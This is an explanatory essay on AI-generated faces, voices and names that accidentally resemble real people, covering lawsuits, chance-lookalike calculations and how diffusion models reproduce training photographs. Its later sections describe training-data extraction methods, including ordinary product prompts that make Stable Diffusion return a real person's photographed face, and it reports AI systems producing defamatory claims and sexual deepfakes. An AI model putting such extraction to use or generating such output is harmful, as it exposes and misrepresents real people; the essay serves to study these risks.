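# Accidental Resemblance to Real People in AI-Generated Output, and What Is Owed to Them

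## What does it mean for generated output to resemble a real person by accident?

David Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, is suing Google because he and some friends and former co-workers think the male voice in its podcast-making tool, NotebookLM, sounds like his. Google says it paid a professional actor for the voice, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026).

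Generative models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text, pictures or sound and produce new material of the same kind. Some of that material resembles a real person who never agreed to it. A generated face in an advertisement looks like somebody's neighbour, or a chatbot attaches a made-up crime to a real name. In such cases the output matches the person's likeness, meaning the features by which other people recognize someone, such as face, voice or name.

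People naturally call a match with a real person an accident when nobody asked for that person. The match may come from the person's own photographs, if the model learned from them, or from luck alone. It is often impossible to tell which from the output.

### How the models work

Image models are trained mostly on pictures with captions. The training program treats each picture of a cat as one draw from all possible cat pictures, and it adjusts the model's weights until the model's own cat pictures have similar statistics. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives lawyers roughly this account.

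A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will give "time" a high probability. A sampling procedure then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Most such procedures are partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Many image models start with random noise and remove it in steps, each guided by the caption. Neither basic procedure checks whether a generated name or face belongs to a real person.

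Most output recombines what many examples have in common. Occasionally, a model memorizes a particular example, meaning it retains the example closely enough to reproduce it. Memorization happens during training and a prompt only reveals it, which is why Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the idea that a user who types an odd prompt causes the copying.

One more piece of machinery matters, because researchers need a number for how alike two faces are. They take it from face-recognition software, which turns a photograph into a face embedding: a list of numbers, arranged so that similar faces have similar lists. Schroff (2015), in *FaceNet*, gave the idea an influential form, training a network so that the distance between two lists stands directly for the similarity of the faces. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) follows a picture through a current system. A surveillance scene of about two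 million pixel values goes in. The software finds five landmarks on the face, cuts out and straightens a patch of 12,544 pixels, and reduces the patch to 512 numbers. To compare two faces with lists *a* and *b*, it computes the cosine similarity,

sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Above some threshold the software reports the same person. Engineers set the threshold by the false match rate they can live with, that is, the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly calls a match.

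### Four routes to a resemblance

A model can copy a training example. Researchers gave the image model Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, and got back a grainy, slightly shifted version of a photograph of her from the training data. Getting memorized data out of a model like this is called extraction. Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve that term for deliberate attempts and call any such copy regurgitation, whether or not it was intended. Whether someone sought the copy or got it by accident probably matters little to the person in the photograph.

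A model can also reproduce a person without reproducing any picture. Cooper and Grimmelmann's example is a generated image of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, England. He is recognizable, but the image is not memorization in their sense because no such picture existed to copy. When a model reproduces the face of someone in its training photographs this way, it is called identity leakage. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) examined nine collections of synthetic faces and found that most of the images drew on several real identities at once, so a face described as leaked is often a blend of several people's faces.

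In *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (2021), experimenters encoded the faces of 500 real people as lists of numbers and blended them, making each new face a weighted combination of *N* of those lists. With equal weights, each person supplies half of the result when two faces are combined, and a tenth when ten are. Many generators have no explicit formula of this kind. The mixture results from training, which makes it harder to say whose faces contributed and how much. In video, the resemblance can also change from frame to frame. 市象 (2026) reported in *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* that a producer of AI short dramas, whose team held its own portrait rights, still got warnings that a character had come to look like a film star in some frame.

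Output can also resemble someone by pure coincidence, when the model never had that person's data. How often this happens depends on how closely human faces resemble one another. Real people also look alike by coincidence. *FaceKit* (2026), which describes a toolkit for studying faces in rare diseases, notes that this happens among children with the same syndrome, and it attributes to the generator only the similarity above that level.

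The last route requires no resemblance in the content. A model can attach a real person's name to a false statement, or make up a phone number that belongs to someone, and that detail identifies the person even if everything else is invented. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation over statements by its AI that he alleges are false. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Google was ordered to defend the suit in July 2026.

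When someone requests an imitation, by contrast, they choose the person to be imitated, so nobody can claim the resemblance was accidental. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports on women who are suing Elon Musk's AI company over sexual deepfakes of them that its model Grok generated. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) describes tools that let a user upload a few photographs of a person and train an image model to depict that person in any setting.

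Greene's dispute could fall into several of these categories, because Google could have produced the same recording in different ways. The complaint in *Greene v. Google* (2026) alleges "deliberate acts of theft" and that Google trained the tool on copies of Greene's voice, though The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the complaint offers no proof of this. If the allegation is right, the voice is a leaked identity or plain imitation. If Google hired an actor who happens to sound like Greene, the resemblance is a coincidence. If Google chose the actor *for* sounding like Greene, it is imitation again. Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, its attempt to have the claims thrown out at the start, so the suit is continuing.

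### Coincidental generation

Suchow and Gürkan (2023), in *Coincidental Generation*, use that term for output that people could mistake for a real person (or other existing thing) outside the training data, though no one intended the resemblance. To qualify, the output must be generated, confusable, out-of-sample and coincidental.

Suppose a marketer uses a face generator to make a poster for a dental clinic, and a nurse across town sees her own face on it.

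- *Generated.* A model has to have made the face anew. If the marketer had retouched a photograph of the nurse, there would be a source picture and an ordinary dispute about using it.
- *Confusable.* The face has to be close enough that people are likely to take it for hers. Sharing her haircut gives her no claim on a poster.
- *Out-of-sample.* The nurse must not be in the training data. If she is, her own photographs may have produced the match, and the case is one of memorization or identity leakage.
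- *Coincidental.* The confusion has to be a side effect that nobody intended. A marketer who had asked for "a face like that nurse's" would be imitating her.

Suchow and Gürkan say that output does not count as generated when someone selects it from a set that already exists. Read strictly, this excludes a marketer who picks the poster face from a library of synthetic stock photographs, although such libraries are among their own examples of where the problem arises. Presumably the library's owner generated the face. The definition also covers only how the face came to exist, not what happens later. If the nurse complains and the clinic leaves the poster up, the resemblance is still a coincidence, but the clinic has now decided to keep using the face.

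The out-of-sample condition is the hard one to check in practice, because neither the nurse nor the marketer can do so unless the developer discloses the training data.

### Training members and outsiders

That condition divides the people affected into two groups. A training member is someone whose photographs, voice or details were in the training data. An outsider is someone who was not in the data but whom an output may still match. Almost everyone is an outsider to a generator trained only on FFHQ, a standard research collection of 70,000 face photographs. Suchow and Gürkan compare those 70,000 faces with 7.8 billion living people, which means that at most about one person in 110,000 is a member. The training data for models that learn from pictures across the whole web includes many more people, most of whom have no way of finding out that they are in it.

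Most people whose data is used for training have not consented, because nobody asked them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that face-recognition researchers have typically built their datasets by scraping the web in bulk, and The Philadelphia Inquirer says much the same about the speech and writing used to train tools like NotebookLM. Someone who put a holiday photograph online agreed, at most, to let people look at it.

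The problem is harder with outsiders, because nobody can know whose permission to seek until the face appears on the poster. A form for withdrawing photographs from training does not help someone whose photographs were never used. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a trained model's output, does not help either, because the outsider's data contributed nothing. Another person's consent is also not enough. If Google's account is true, the actor agreed to lend a voice, but could not agree on behalf of everyone who sounds similar.

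Not everybody thinks outsiders have a grievance. *StyleID* (2022), a paper on anonymizing faces, grants that a generated face may match a real person and compares this to two people who happen to look the same, which in a world of eight billion is "not seen as privacy concern". This is partly right, since nobody owes the nurse an apology for being her double. But the comparison is weaker for the poster. A human double lives her own life, and people who meet her soon notice that she is somebody else. A generated face belongs to nobody who could correct the mistake, and it appears wherever its user puts it.

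### Who is involved, and who is looking

The path from the training data to the nurse involves several parties. The developer chooses the data and trains the model. A deploying company, often a different firm, builds the model into a product and decides whether to filter its inputs and outputs. A user writes the prompt and chooses what to publish. Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the process into eight stages and stress that a decision at one stage can change the legal position of someone several stages away. Bariach and colleagues add that most of the harm comes with distribution, since a user viewing a generated picture alone knows it is artificial.

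Resemblance depends on a viewer. Bariach and colleagues reviewed more than a century of disputes over likeness and concluded that a consensus of viewers determines what counts as one, because there is no objective trait to measure. But viewers differ a great deal. A patient who saw the nurse once may take the poster for her, while her sister sees at once that the jaw is wrong. Or the sister may recognize her in the poster, while most passers-by, who have never met her, see only a dental advertisement. One of Greene's former colleagues, the podcast host Mike Pesca, recognized Greene in NotebookLM immediately, but other listeners named the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the hosts of a comedy show. Such disagreement can unsettle even the person concerned. The actress Feng, who believes that an AI drama used her face, told reporters that after strangers had debated the likeness online she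 no longer knew what she looked like, according to 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门* (2026).

Software can also measure how alike two faces are, but its measurements do not quite match what people see. *Finding your Lookalike* (2018) reports an experiment in which people saw two pairs of faces and chose the pair that was more alike. When one pair was close in embedding distance, the software's measure of difference, and the other was far apart, people nearly always agreed with the software. When both pairs were close, agreement fell to 66.43%, where guessing would give 50%. Embedding distance is therefore useful for ruling out faces that look nothing like a particular person's, but rather poor at predicting which close match would fool that person's friends.

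Suchow and Gürkan describe a range of possible standards, from counting a picture as a likeness if any viewer would accept it as one to counting it only if the viewer who knows the person best would. They would choose a standard based on the stakes. Where privacy is critical, it may be important that no viewer mistakes the picture for the person, and elsewhere it may be enough that a typical viewer would not. That seems sensible, but the typical viewer of the poster is a stranger to the nurse, and the people she lives among, who know her, might still mistake the picture for her.

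## How likely is an invented face to match a living person by chance?

Suchow and Gürkan think the nurse's case is typical. They argue that every synthetic portrait captures the likeness of an actual person, whether living, dead or not yet born, because real faces are so similar to one another that an invented one always closely resembles somebody's.

### The nearest-neighbour argument

In this argument, each face is a point in a "face space", where faces that look alike lie close together. Distances in this space reflect what human viewers can tell apart, so they differ from distances between face embeddings. The argument depends on four quantities.

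- *N* is the number of people whom the face might match. Besides everyone now living, Suchow and Gürkan consider everyone who will ever have lived, 200 billion people by a rough statistical guess.
- *D* is the number of dimensions, roughly the number of independent ways in which faces differ to a viewer. They cite two estimates that put it between 7 and 12, one of them from Suchow's own earlier work.
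- *d*′ is the viewer's sensitivity, averaged over viewers. The more sensitive the viewer, the further apart two given faces are.
- *c* is the threshold, the distance within which a portrait is close enough to count as a likeness.

A portrait then fails to protect the nearest person's privacy when *d*′ × ⟨*r*₁⟩ < *c*, where ⟨*r*₁⟩ is the average distance from a random point to its nearest neighbour.

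If *N* real faces are spread evenly through a space of volume 1, a ball grown around a synthetic face will fill, on average, 1/*N* of the space by the time it touches a real one. The ball's radius is then the distance to the nearest real face, and it shrinks only as the *D*-th root of the volume in *D* dimensions. Doubling the number of people halves that distance in one dimension, but in ten dimensions halving it takes 1,024 times as many people.

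Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti (2003), in *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution*, derived the exact average. For the nearest neighbour it is

⟨*r*₁(*N*)⟩ = [Γ(*D*/2 + 1)]^(1/*D*) / √π × Γ(1 + 1/*D*) × Γ(*N*) / Γ(*N* + 1/*D*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (Γ(6) = 5! = 120). Suchow and Gürkan print this with a misplaced bracket in the first term. They also give a shortcut, (1/*N*)^(1/*D*), which Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti call "extremely crude". It does little damage at *D* = 10, but at *D* = 100 it gives 0.8 where the full formula gives 2.0.

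Take *N* = 8 billion and *D* = 10. The first factor is 120^(1/10)/√π, or 0.91. The second is 0.95, and the last is very nearly *N*^(−1/10), or 0.10. Their product is about 0.09. For comparison, the root-mean-square distance between two random points in a cube with sides of length 1 is √(*D*/6), which is 1.3 in ten dimensions.

| Dimensions | Distance to the nearest of 8 billion | Typical distance between two random people | Nearest as a share of typical |
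|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7% |
| 12 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 48% |

Only the last column means much, since the volume of 1 is arbitrary. In ten dimensions the closest person on Earth is about fifteen times closer than a random stranger. In a hundred dimensions the closest of 8 billion people is still half as far away as a random stranger, and would hardly count as a double. (The formula also ignores the edges of the cube, where neighbours are scarcer, so the true figure for a hundred dimensions is higher still.)

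Suchow and Gürkan also reason in the other direction, from lookalikes to the number of dimensions. They argue that face space must have few dimensions, because strangers sometimes look extremely alike, which could not happen if faces were spread evenly through a space of many dimensions. This is suggestive, but lookalikes could also occur in a space of many dimensions if faces were clustered.

Including the dead and the unborn in *N* makes little difference, since even with 200 billion people the nearest distance at *D* = 10 falls only from 0.09 to 0.06. Limiting *N* to a smaller group has a larger effect. Among the 100,000 residents of a town, the closest match to the face on the poster would be about 0.27 away, a fifth of the typical distance between strangers. Among the 5,000 or so faces that an average person knows, it would be 0.37 away. So a near-double may well exist somewhere, but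 few of the people who walk past the poster will know that person.

### How close is close enough?

At *D* = 10, the argument works if viewers confuse faces that are 7% as far apart as two random strangers' faces. Whether they do depends on *c*, which Suchow and Gürkan never measure.

*Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a measurement. In the study, 26 people arranged 232 pairs of computer-generated faces on a touchscreen according to how different the two faces in each pair looked. They also placed a line below which both pictures seemed to show the same person. Pairs that were moderately far apart in a statistical model of faces often fell below the line. This suggests a threshold much more generous than 7%, at least for viewers who have never met the person. The comparison is loose, though, because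 the model was based on 200 scanned adults and the faces were not photographs.

People who know a face judge it differently from people who don't. *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* describes an experiment in which participants sorted 40 photographs into one pile per person. The photographs showed only two people, but participants who did not know them made a median of 7.5 piles, and none of the 20 got it right. Participants who knew them were almost perfect. A threshold based on the first group's judgments would be badly wrong for the second.

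Suchow is more careful in an essay for general readers, The Wire's *Does Someone out There Look Exactly Like You?*. Even identical twins probably don't count as identical if the standard is that nobody could ever learn to tell them apart. A double is also unlikely if it has to fool the best untrained recognizers. Suchow finds one plausible only if it has to fool just the average untrained person, and the claim about every synthetic portrait presumably needs the same restriction.

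The essay also describes a person's appearance as a path through face space, because people age, tan, diet and shave. The formula represents each person as a single point. It therefore underestimates the chance of a match, because a synthetic face could also match the nurse as she looked ten years ago in one particular light.

The claim also assumes that faces are spread evenly, but real faces probably crowd around the middle and thin out towards the extremes. If the spread were even, the average distance would be nearly a guarantee, because at *D* = 10 only one synthetic face in a hundred would have its nearest neighbour more than about 22% further away than average. With an uneven spread, a very unusual invented face may have no double at all, so "every" is the weakest word in the claim. "Most" is safer, because a model that imitates its training data will seldom produce very unusual faces.

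### The celebrity test

Suchow and Gürkan ran one experiment, in which they gave 1,000 synthetic portraits to Amazon Rekognition, a commercial recognizer that can name famous people. None of the portraits was meant to show anyone, but the software named a celebrity in 144 of them. They then paired each of these portraits with a real photograph of the celebrity named and compared the software's confidence scores. The synthetic portrait scored higher than the photograph in 15% of the pairs, or roughly 21 of the original 1,000 portraits (2.1%).

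The experiment lacks a control, because nobody ran the recognizer on 1,000 photographs of ordinary people to see how often it would call them celebrities. If that figure were also about 14%, synthetic faces would be no more prone to chance matches than real ones. The theory roughly predicts this, but the experiment could not show it. The 15% figure is also shaky, because it comes from about 22 pairs with a single real photograph each, and a poor photograph would make the synthetic face look good by comparison.

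Some of the matches may not be coincidences, because famous people are photographed a lot and the model may have been trained on pictures of them. Suchow and Gürkan do not report checking whether any of the celebrities were in the training data.

Last, the recognizer probably makes different mistakes than a person would. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 177 people with 10 face-recognition networks. People and networks tended to agree on how alike two photographs of the *same* person looked, but they disagreed strikingly about photographs of different people, and a coincidental match always involves different people. The 2.1% is therefore weak evidence of how many portraits a passer-by would mistake for a particular living person.

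### Lookalikes among real people

There is little research on real doubles, which would help answer this question. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) describes what people know about the distinctiveness of faces as incomplete and often anecdotal. In one anecdote that Suchow recounts, an Irish woman named Niamh Geaney found an unrelated double in Dublin within two weeks of looking, and later found two more, in Genoa and Sligo.

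The best-known evidence that a chance match is unlikely comes from Lucas and Henneberg (2015), in *Are human faces unique?*. They searched a database of 3,982 people for pairs with exactly the same facial measurements. Combining at most seven measurements was always enough to eliminate duplicates, and with eight they put the chance of finding one at less than one in a trillion. Meester, Preneel and Wenmackers (2019), in *Reply to Lucas & Henneberg*, objected that such figures had no probabilistic model behind them and that the popular summary did not match the published findings. Any such model would have to account for correlations between measurements, since a long face tends to be long in several of them.

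Even if the trillion figure were right, it would not affect Suchow and Gürkan's argument, because their nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.09 and is not an exact match. Two people can differ slightly in every measurement and still look similar enough for an acquaintance across the street to mistake one for the other.

*Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (Joshi, Rigau and colleagues, 2022) studied unrelated people whom recognition software had picked out as doubles. The doubles had similar genotypes but differed in DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA) and in their microbes. The genetic similarity makes it unlikely that the photographs alone created the resemblance. It also supports the idea that faces cluster, since people with common combinations of genes would have more doubles than others. But because the study started from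 pairs who already looked alike, it doesn't show how common doubles are.

*Identical Twins as a Facial Similarity Benchmark for Human Facial Recognition* (McCauley, Soleymani and colleagues, 2021) is the most useful source on how often unrelated people look alike. The researchers trained a network to score how similar two faces look, used identical twins to set the scale, and applied it to 15,455 unrelated people, many of them celebrities. With the threshold set at the similarity of an average pair of twins, 39.8% of these people had at least one lookalike in the set. With it set at the similarity of the most alike quarter of twins, 1.475% did, or 228 people.

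The network was trained on photographs taken under good conditions, so its scores for celebrity snapshots are less reliable. McCauley and colleagues also compared it with a commercial recognizer and found that the two can give different results for the same faces. In the examples they show of unrelated people whom the recognizer scored as highly similar, no pair reached the twin level on their own scale.

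### How many distinguishable faces are there?

Another approach is to ask how many faces fit into face space before they overlap. If that number were far below 8 billion, some people would have to share a face.

Estimates vary enormously. *On the Capacity of Face Representation* (2017) found that one type of face representation could separate about 100,000 people if it could confuse 1% of pairs, but only 70 if it could confuse 0.001%. Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023), in *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, estimated how many distinct faces a generator can produce. They modelled all of a generator's faces as a large cap on a sphere and each identity as a small cap, then divided the large cap's area by the small cap's. For the face generator StyleGAN3, they estimated at most 562 distinct faces at an error rate of 10%, about 18,000 at 1%, and 1.43 million at 0.1%.

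So the older estimate falls as the permitted error falls, while Boddeti and colleagues' estimate rises. They seem to measure different things. The older one is the number of people the software can tell apart within the permitted error, which is harder when fewer mistakes are allowed. In Boddeti and colleagues' method, a stricter threshold shrinks the small caps, so more of them fit. Neither number describes what a human viewer could distinguish. At an error rate of 0.1%, software would match any face with some 8 million living people.

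The newest and largest estimate comes from *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on giving robots and AI agents faces that belong to no real person. The researchers found that 269 of a recognizer's 512 dimensions held over 95% of the variation among 360,232 real people. They calculated that a sphere of that many dimensions has room for at least 74 billion separable faces, about nine for every living person. But when they lowered the maximum cosine similarity allowed between faces from 0.391 to 0.360, the guaranteed minimum fell to 1.8 billion, less than one per living person.

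Razeghi (2026), in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification*, points out that a count of distinguishable synthetic identities applies only to one generator, one recognizer and one threshold. Different recognizers can need different thresholds even when the permitted error rate is the same. And even if face space has room for billions more distinguishable faces, most people and most generated faces could be concentrated in the same part of it.

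The matches that Ji and colleagues counted are more telling. Of 10,000 identities from an ordinary generator, DCFace, 27.6% matched someone among the 360,232 real people. The figure for Vec2Face was 46%, but it works from the embeddings of real people, so its matches are hardly chance. Some of DCFace's matches may also be leaks rather than coincidences, and telling the two apart requires separate methods. Ji and colleagues' own generator is designed to place faces in the gaps between real people, yet 1.4% of the million faces it produced still matched someone. When they added 180,000 people whom the generator had not been set to avoid, another 0.83% of the faces matched someone.

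All these samples are tiny compared with the world's population, but their match rates can be scaled up to 8 billion people. The strictest level in McCauley and colleagues' data would give each person about 7,700 lookalikes on average. Ji and colleagues' newcomers would give each gap-seeking face about 370. If Rekognition covers 8 million celebrities, as Suchow and Gürkan say, their 2.1% would give each synthetic portrait about 21. These estimates are crude. They assume that celebrities and people with photographs on the web are typical of everyone, and an average of 370 could include many faces with no match. Still, all three methods give averages far above one, so a typical invented face very probably has living doubles, as judged by software.

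### Why averaged faces change the odds

This section has so far treated an invented face as a random draw from the range of human faces, but faces in commercial output often aren't random. *AI短剧"千人一面"为哪般* (Beijing Evening News, 2026) looked at more than a hundred Chinese AI short dramas and found the same few faces everywhere. One viewer told characters apart by their clothes, and the two male leads in one drama looked almost identical. An expert at the Beijing Science Center explained that the training data favours regular, attractive faces and producers then pick the results that fit mainstream taste, so the faces drift towards an "aesthetic average" and lose their individual features.

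This raises the number of chance matches, because the middle of face space is where most people are. Suppose that faces vary along *D* dimensions, each following a bell curve of the same width, and that a model keeps only a fraction *v* of the natural variance. The expected number of real people within a small fixed distance of a generated face then grows by a factor of

(2 / (1 + *v*))^(*D*/2).

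With ten dimensions, halving the variance gives about four times as many doubles. A perfectly average face (*v* = 0) would have 32 times as many as a randomly chosen person. In *FaceKit*, synthetic faces modelled on people with rare diseases varied only slightly less than the real ones, with a median variance ratio of 0.94 across measurements. By this formula, that would give only about 16% more doubles. Nobody seems to have measured *v* for the dramas, but *v* is presumably far lower when viewers cannot tell the leads apart.

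Averaging also means that people with regular, conventionally attractive faces will get most of the accidental matches, and people with unusual faces will get fewer than the even-scattering model predicts. Each match probably does less harm in one respect, because a face that slightly resembles thousands of people does not identify any one of them. But a face that appears in a hundred dramas reaches far more viewers than one on a poster, and some of those viewers will know someone it resembles.

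The dramas are poor evidence about chance, however, because the likenesses may have come from real photographs. Two ordinary people told Beijing Evening News that AI characters looked like them, and one said that friends saw the likeness from every angle. Both remembered uploading photographs of themselves to AI photo apps. Producers also admitted that the quickest way to keep a character's face stable is to take frontal photographs of a real person, who may be an ordinary member of the public.

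### Voices

There seems to be no comparable work on voices. Suchow and Gürkan mention a radio producer whose voice-synthesis tool accidentally reproduces a famous person's voice, but do the calculation only for faces. To repeat it for voices, someone would need to estimate how many dimensions listeners use to tell voices apart and how close two voices must be before a typical listener confuses them.

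McLachian argues in *Is every human voice and fingerprint really unique?* that nobody knows whether voices or fingerprints are unique, although banks have sold voice recognition on the promise that a voice is as unique as a fingerprint. Some people may well have a unique voice, but there is no way to know who they are. In Greene's dispute with Google, this means nobody can say how many professional speakers sound enough like Greene to fool a former colleague.

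## How do image models come to reproduce photographs of real people?

People whose photographs are in a model's training data face a risk beyond chance resemblance, because the model can output a copy of one of those photographs. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) obtained the grainy copy of Ann Graham Lotz's portrait this way in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which later papers usually cite under the name of a co-author, Nicholas Carlini. They studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. Most later research on copied photographs is also about diffusion models.

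### How a model comes to store a photograph

In training, a program takes a picture *x* and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

*x*′ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*.

Here *a* ranges from 1 (the clean picture) to 0 (pure noise). The network predicts the added noise, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. At each step of generation, the software removes some of the predicted noise.

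Nobody instructs the network to store pictures, but storing them would be the surest way to do well at this task. When errors count by their square, the best guess is an average of the possible answers, and during training the possible answers are the training pictures. So the best guess at the clean picture behind *x*′ is a blend of training pictures *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, in which the share of picture *i* is proportional to

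exp(−‖*x*′ − √*a* · *x*ᵢ‖² / 2(1 − *a*)).

When the noise is heavy, every training picture gets nearly the same weight in the blend, so the result is a blur. As the noise clears, almost all the weight goes to one picture. A network that did this task perfectly would therefore output only training pictures.

Real networks fall short of this, partly because their capacity is limited. Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights and learned from 160 million images, which is five or six weights per image. A single image at the model's resolution consists of 786,432 numbers. The network therefore has to rely on what the images have in common, and it can store close copies of only a few.

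Pictures with many copies are the most likely to be among those few. A portrait that appears in the data 100 times enters the blend 100 times. The network also trains on it 100 times as often, so storing it reduces the error more than storing a picture that appears once.

The caption matters too, because a model that takes prompts learns a different blend for each caption. The blend for "a man in a suit" covers a huge number of pictures, while the blend for a rare name may cover only one photograph and its copies. If 90 of the 100 pictures captioned with somebody's name are copies of the same portrait, the best first guess, made from pure noise, is already nine-tenths that portrait. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which the text mattered about as much as duplication. Copying was common in models that take text and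 much rarer in models that don't.

However, models produce a realistic likeness for some names and make up a face for others, as Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) note in *NAMESAKES*. They have built a test on more than a thousand names to distinguish the two cases.

The way most systems use the prompt then strengthens its pull. At each step the software runs the network twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

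prediction = without + *s* × (with − without).

Stable Diffusion usually sets *s* to 7.5, so if the prompt draws the picture slightly towards a stored photograph, the software multiplies that effect several times. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress copies during generation, describes this as hard to undo because steering a picture too forcefully away from a memorized prompt can make it lose its structure or its connection to the prompt.

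### The 2023 extraction study

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know how many photographs a large model would reproduce. They couldn't compare every output with 160 million training pictures, so they generated many images and filtered them.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" searched Stable Diffusion's training data for near-duplicates and used the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures as prompts. The researchers generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in total. A prompt normally gives a different picture each time, because each run starts from different noise. They therefore flagged images when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, since the model was then probably returning something it had stored. They compared the images tile by tile, because whole images often counted as similar merely for having the same grey background. They then compared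 the flagged images with the training pictures, and counted an image as a copy if its pixels differed from the original's by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This gave 94 copies. Checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye added 13. The reported total is 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. A recognizable person was the main subject in 58% of the copies, or about 63. Most of the others showed products, logos or posters.

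They also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights. For both models, they tried pictures unlike anything else in the training data.

| Model | Pictures tried | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 (0.03%) |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 (2.3%) |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 (0.6%) |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorizes much more than Stable Diffusion. Their figures for duplicated pictures may exaggerate the gap, because the 1,000 most duplicated pictures have more copies on average than the 350,000 most duplicated, and the paper gives no separate figure for Stable Diffusion's top 1,000. The results for unusual pictures are better evidence, since Stable Diffusion copied none of them in a sample 20 times as large as Imagen's. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference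 to Imagen's size, longer training and smaller dataset. The three unusual pictures that Imagen copied each appeared only once in its training data, so a person with just one photograph online isn't necessarily safe from having it copied by such a model.

Nasr and colleagues also compared diffusion models with an older kind of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of one network that makes pictures and another that tries to distinguish them from real ones. The first network never receives a training picture, only corrections based on the second network's output. A diffusion model is trained directly on reconstructing the training pictures. The researchers drew about a million images from each of seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 thumbnail pictures of animals and vehicles. The two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training pictures,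 and the five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150 each. The best model of each type had the same score for image quality, but the diffusion model copied twice as many pictures.

Better models also tended to copy more, which led Nasr and colleagues to warn that the problem may grow as models improve. The pattern is rough, because the second-best GAN copied fewer pictures than two worse ones. There is clearer evidence that different types of model memorize many of the same pictures. One diffusion model and one GAN had memorized 244 of the same pictures, when about 10 would be expected by chance. Some pictures seem to be easier to memorize than others, and nobody yet knows quite why.

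### Removing duplicates, and what it misses

If repeated pictures cause most copying, developers can reduce it by deleting the repeats before training. Nasr and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained a new model, which reproduced 986 training pictures, 23% fewer than the old model's 1,280. They expected deduplication to help more with large models trained on web pictures, where copying depended more strongly on duplication. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues say in *Finding DoRI* (2026) that newer models learn from more carefully deduplicated data and memorize less.

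Deduplication works poorly when only part of a picture repeats. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, identified "template verbatims", outputs that copy most of a training picture but vary part of it. Newer systems still produced them, including some trained on deduplicated data. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures copying region by region and finds it more widespread than tests on whole pictures had suggested.

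Yarkoni and Livni (2025), in *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts*, trace many of these templates to online shops. A shop that prints designs to order can photograph one person in a blank T-shirt and use software to paste each design onto the shirt. It then has a picture for every design, all with the same person, pose and background. Each caption gives the name of the design followed by the same product phrase. A program that looks for duplicate files may well keep all the pictures, because the designs and captions differ. But a network that averages over them blurs the designs together while keeping the person sharp.

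### Copies without an attacker

Nasr and colleagues had to know the exact captions of training pictures, which ordinary users don't know. Yarkoni and Livni instead combined the names of product categories on shopping sites with everyday descriptive words, generated a few dozen pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and checked which pictures matched each other everywhere except on the product. One prompt gave only a colour and a kind of T-shirt, and the model returned the face of a real person.

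Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni tested 108 product phrases in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, a later version of the work. Of these, 43 (40%) led the image model to return memorized templates, and the paper identifies 67 different templates. It doesn't separately count templates with people in them, so the rate for faces is unknown. Many of the products, such as cushions and wall hangings, don't need a person to wear them.

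They could identify one of the people by name. *GQ* had written about this person in 2018, under the headline "The accidental model of the alt-right", after the shop's customers put their own designs on the T-shirts. So this person had already lost control of the photograph before anyone trained an image model on it.

A copy can also identify someone without showing the face. Some of the pictures showed only a torso, but Yarkoni and Livni point out that tattoos, hair and pose can still reveal who a person is. In one case the model reproduced a tattoo from a real photograph in an otherwise different picture. A test that compares whole pictures would miss the copied tattoo, even though its owner might recognize it.

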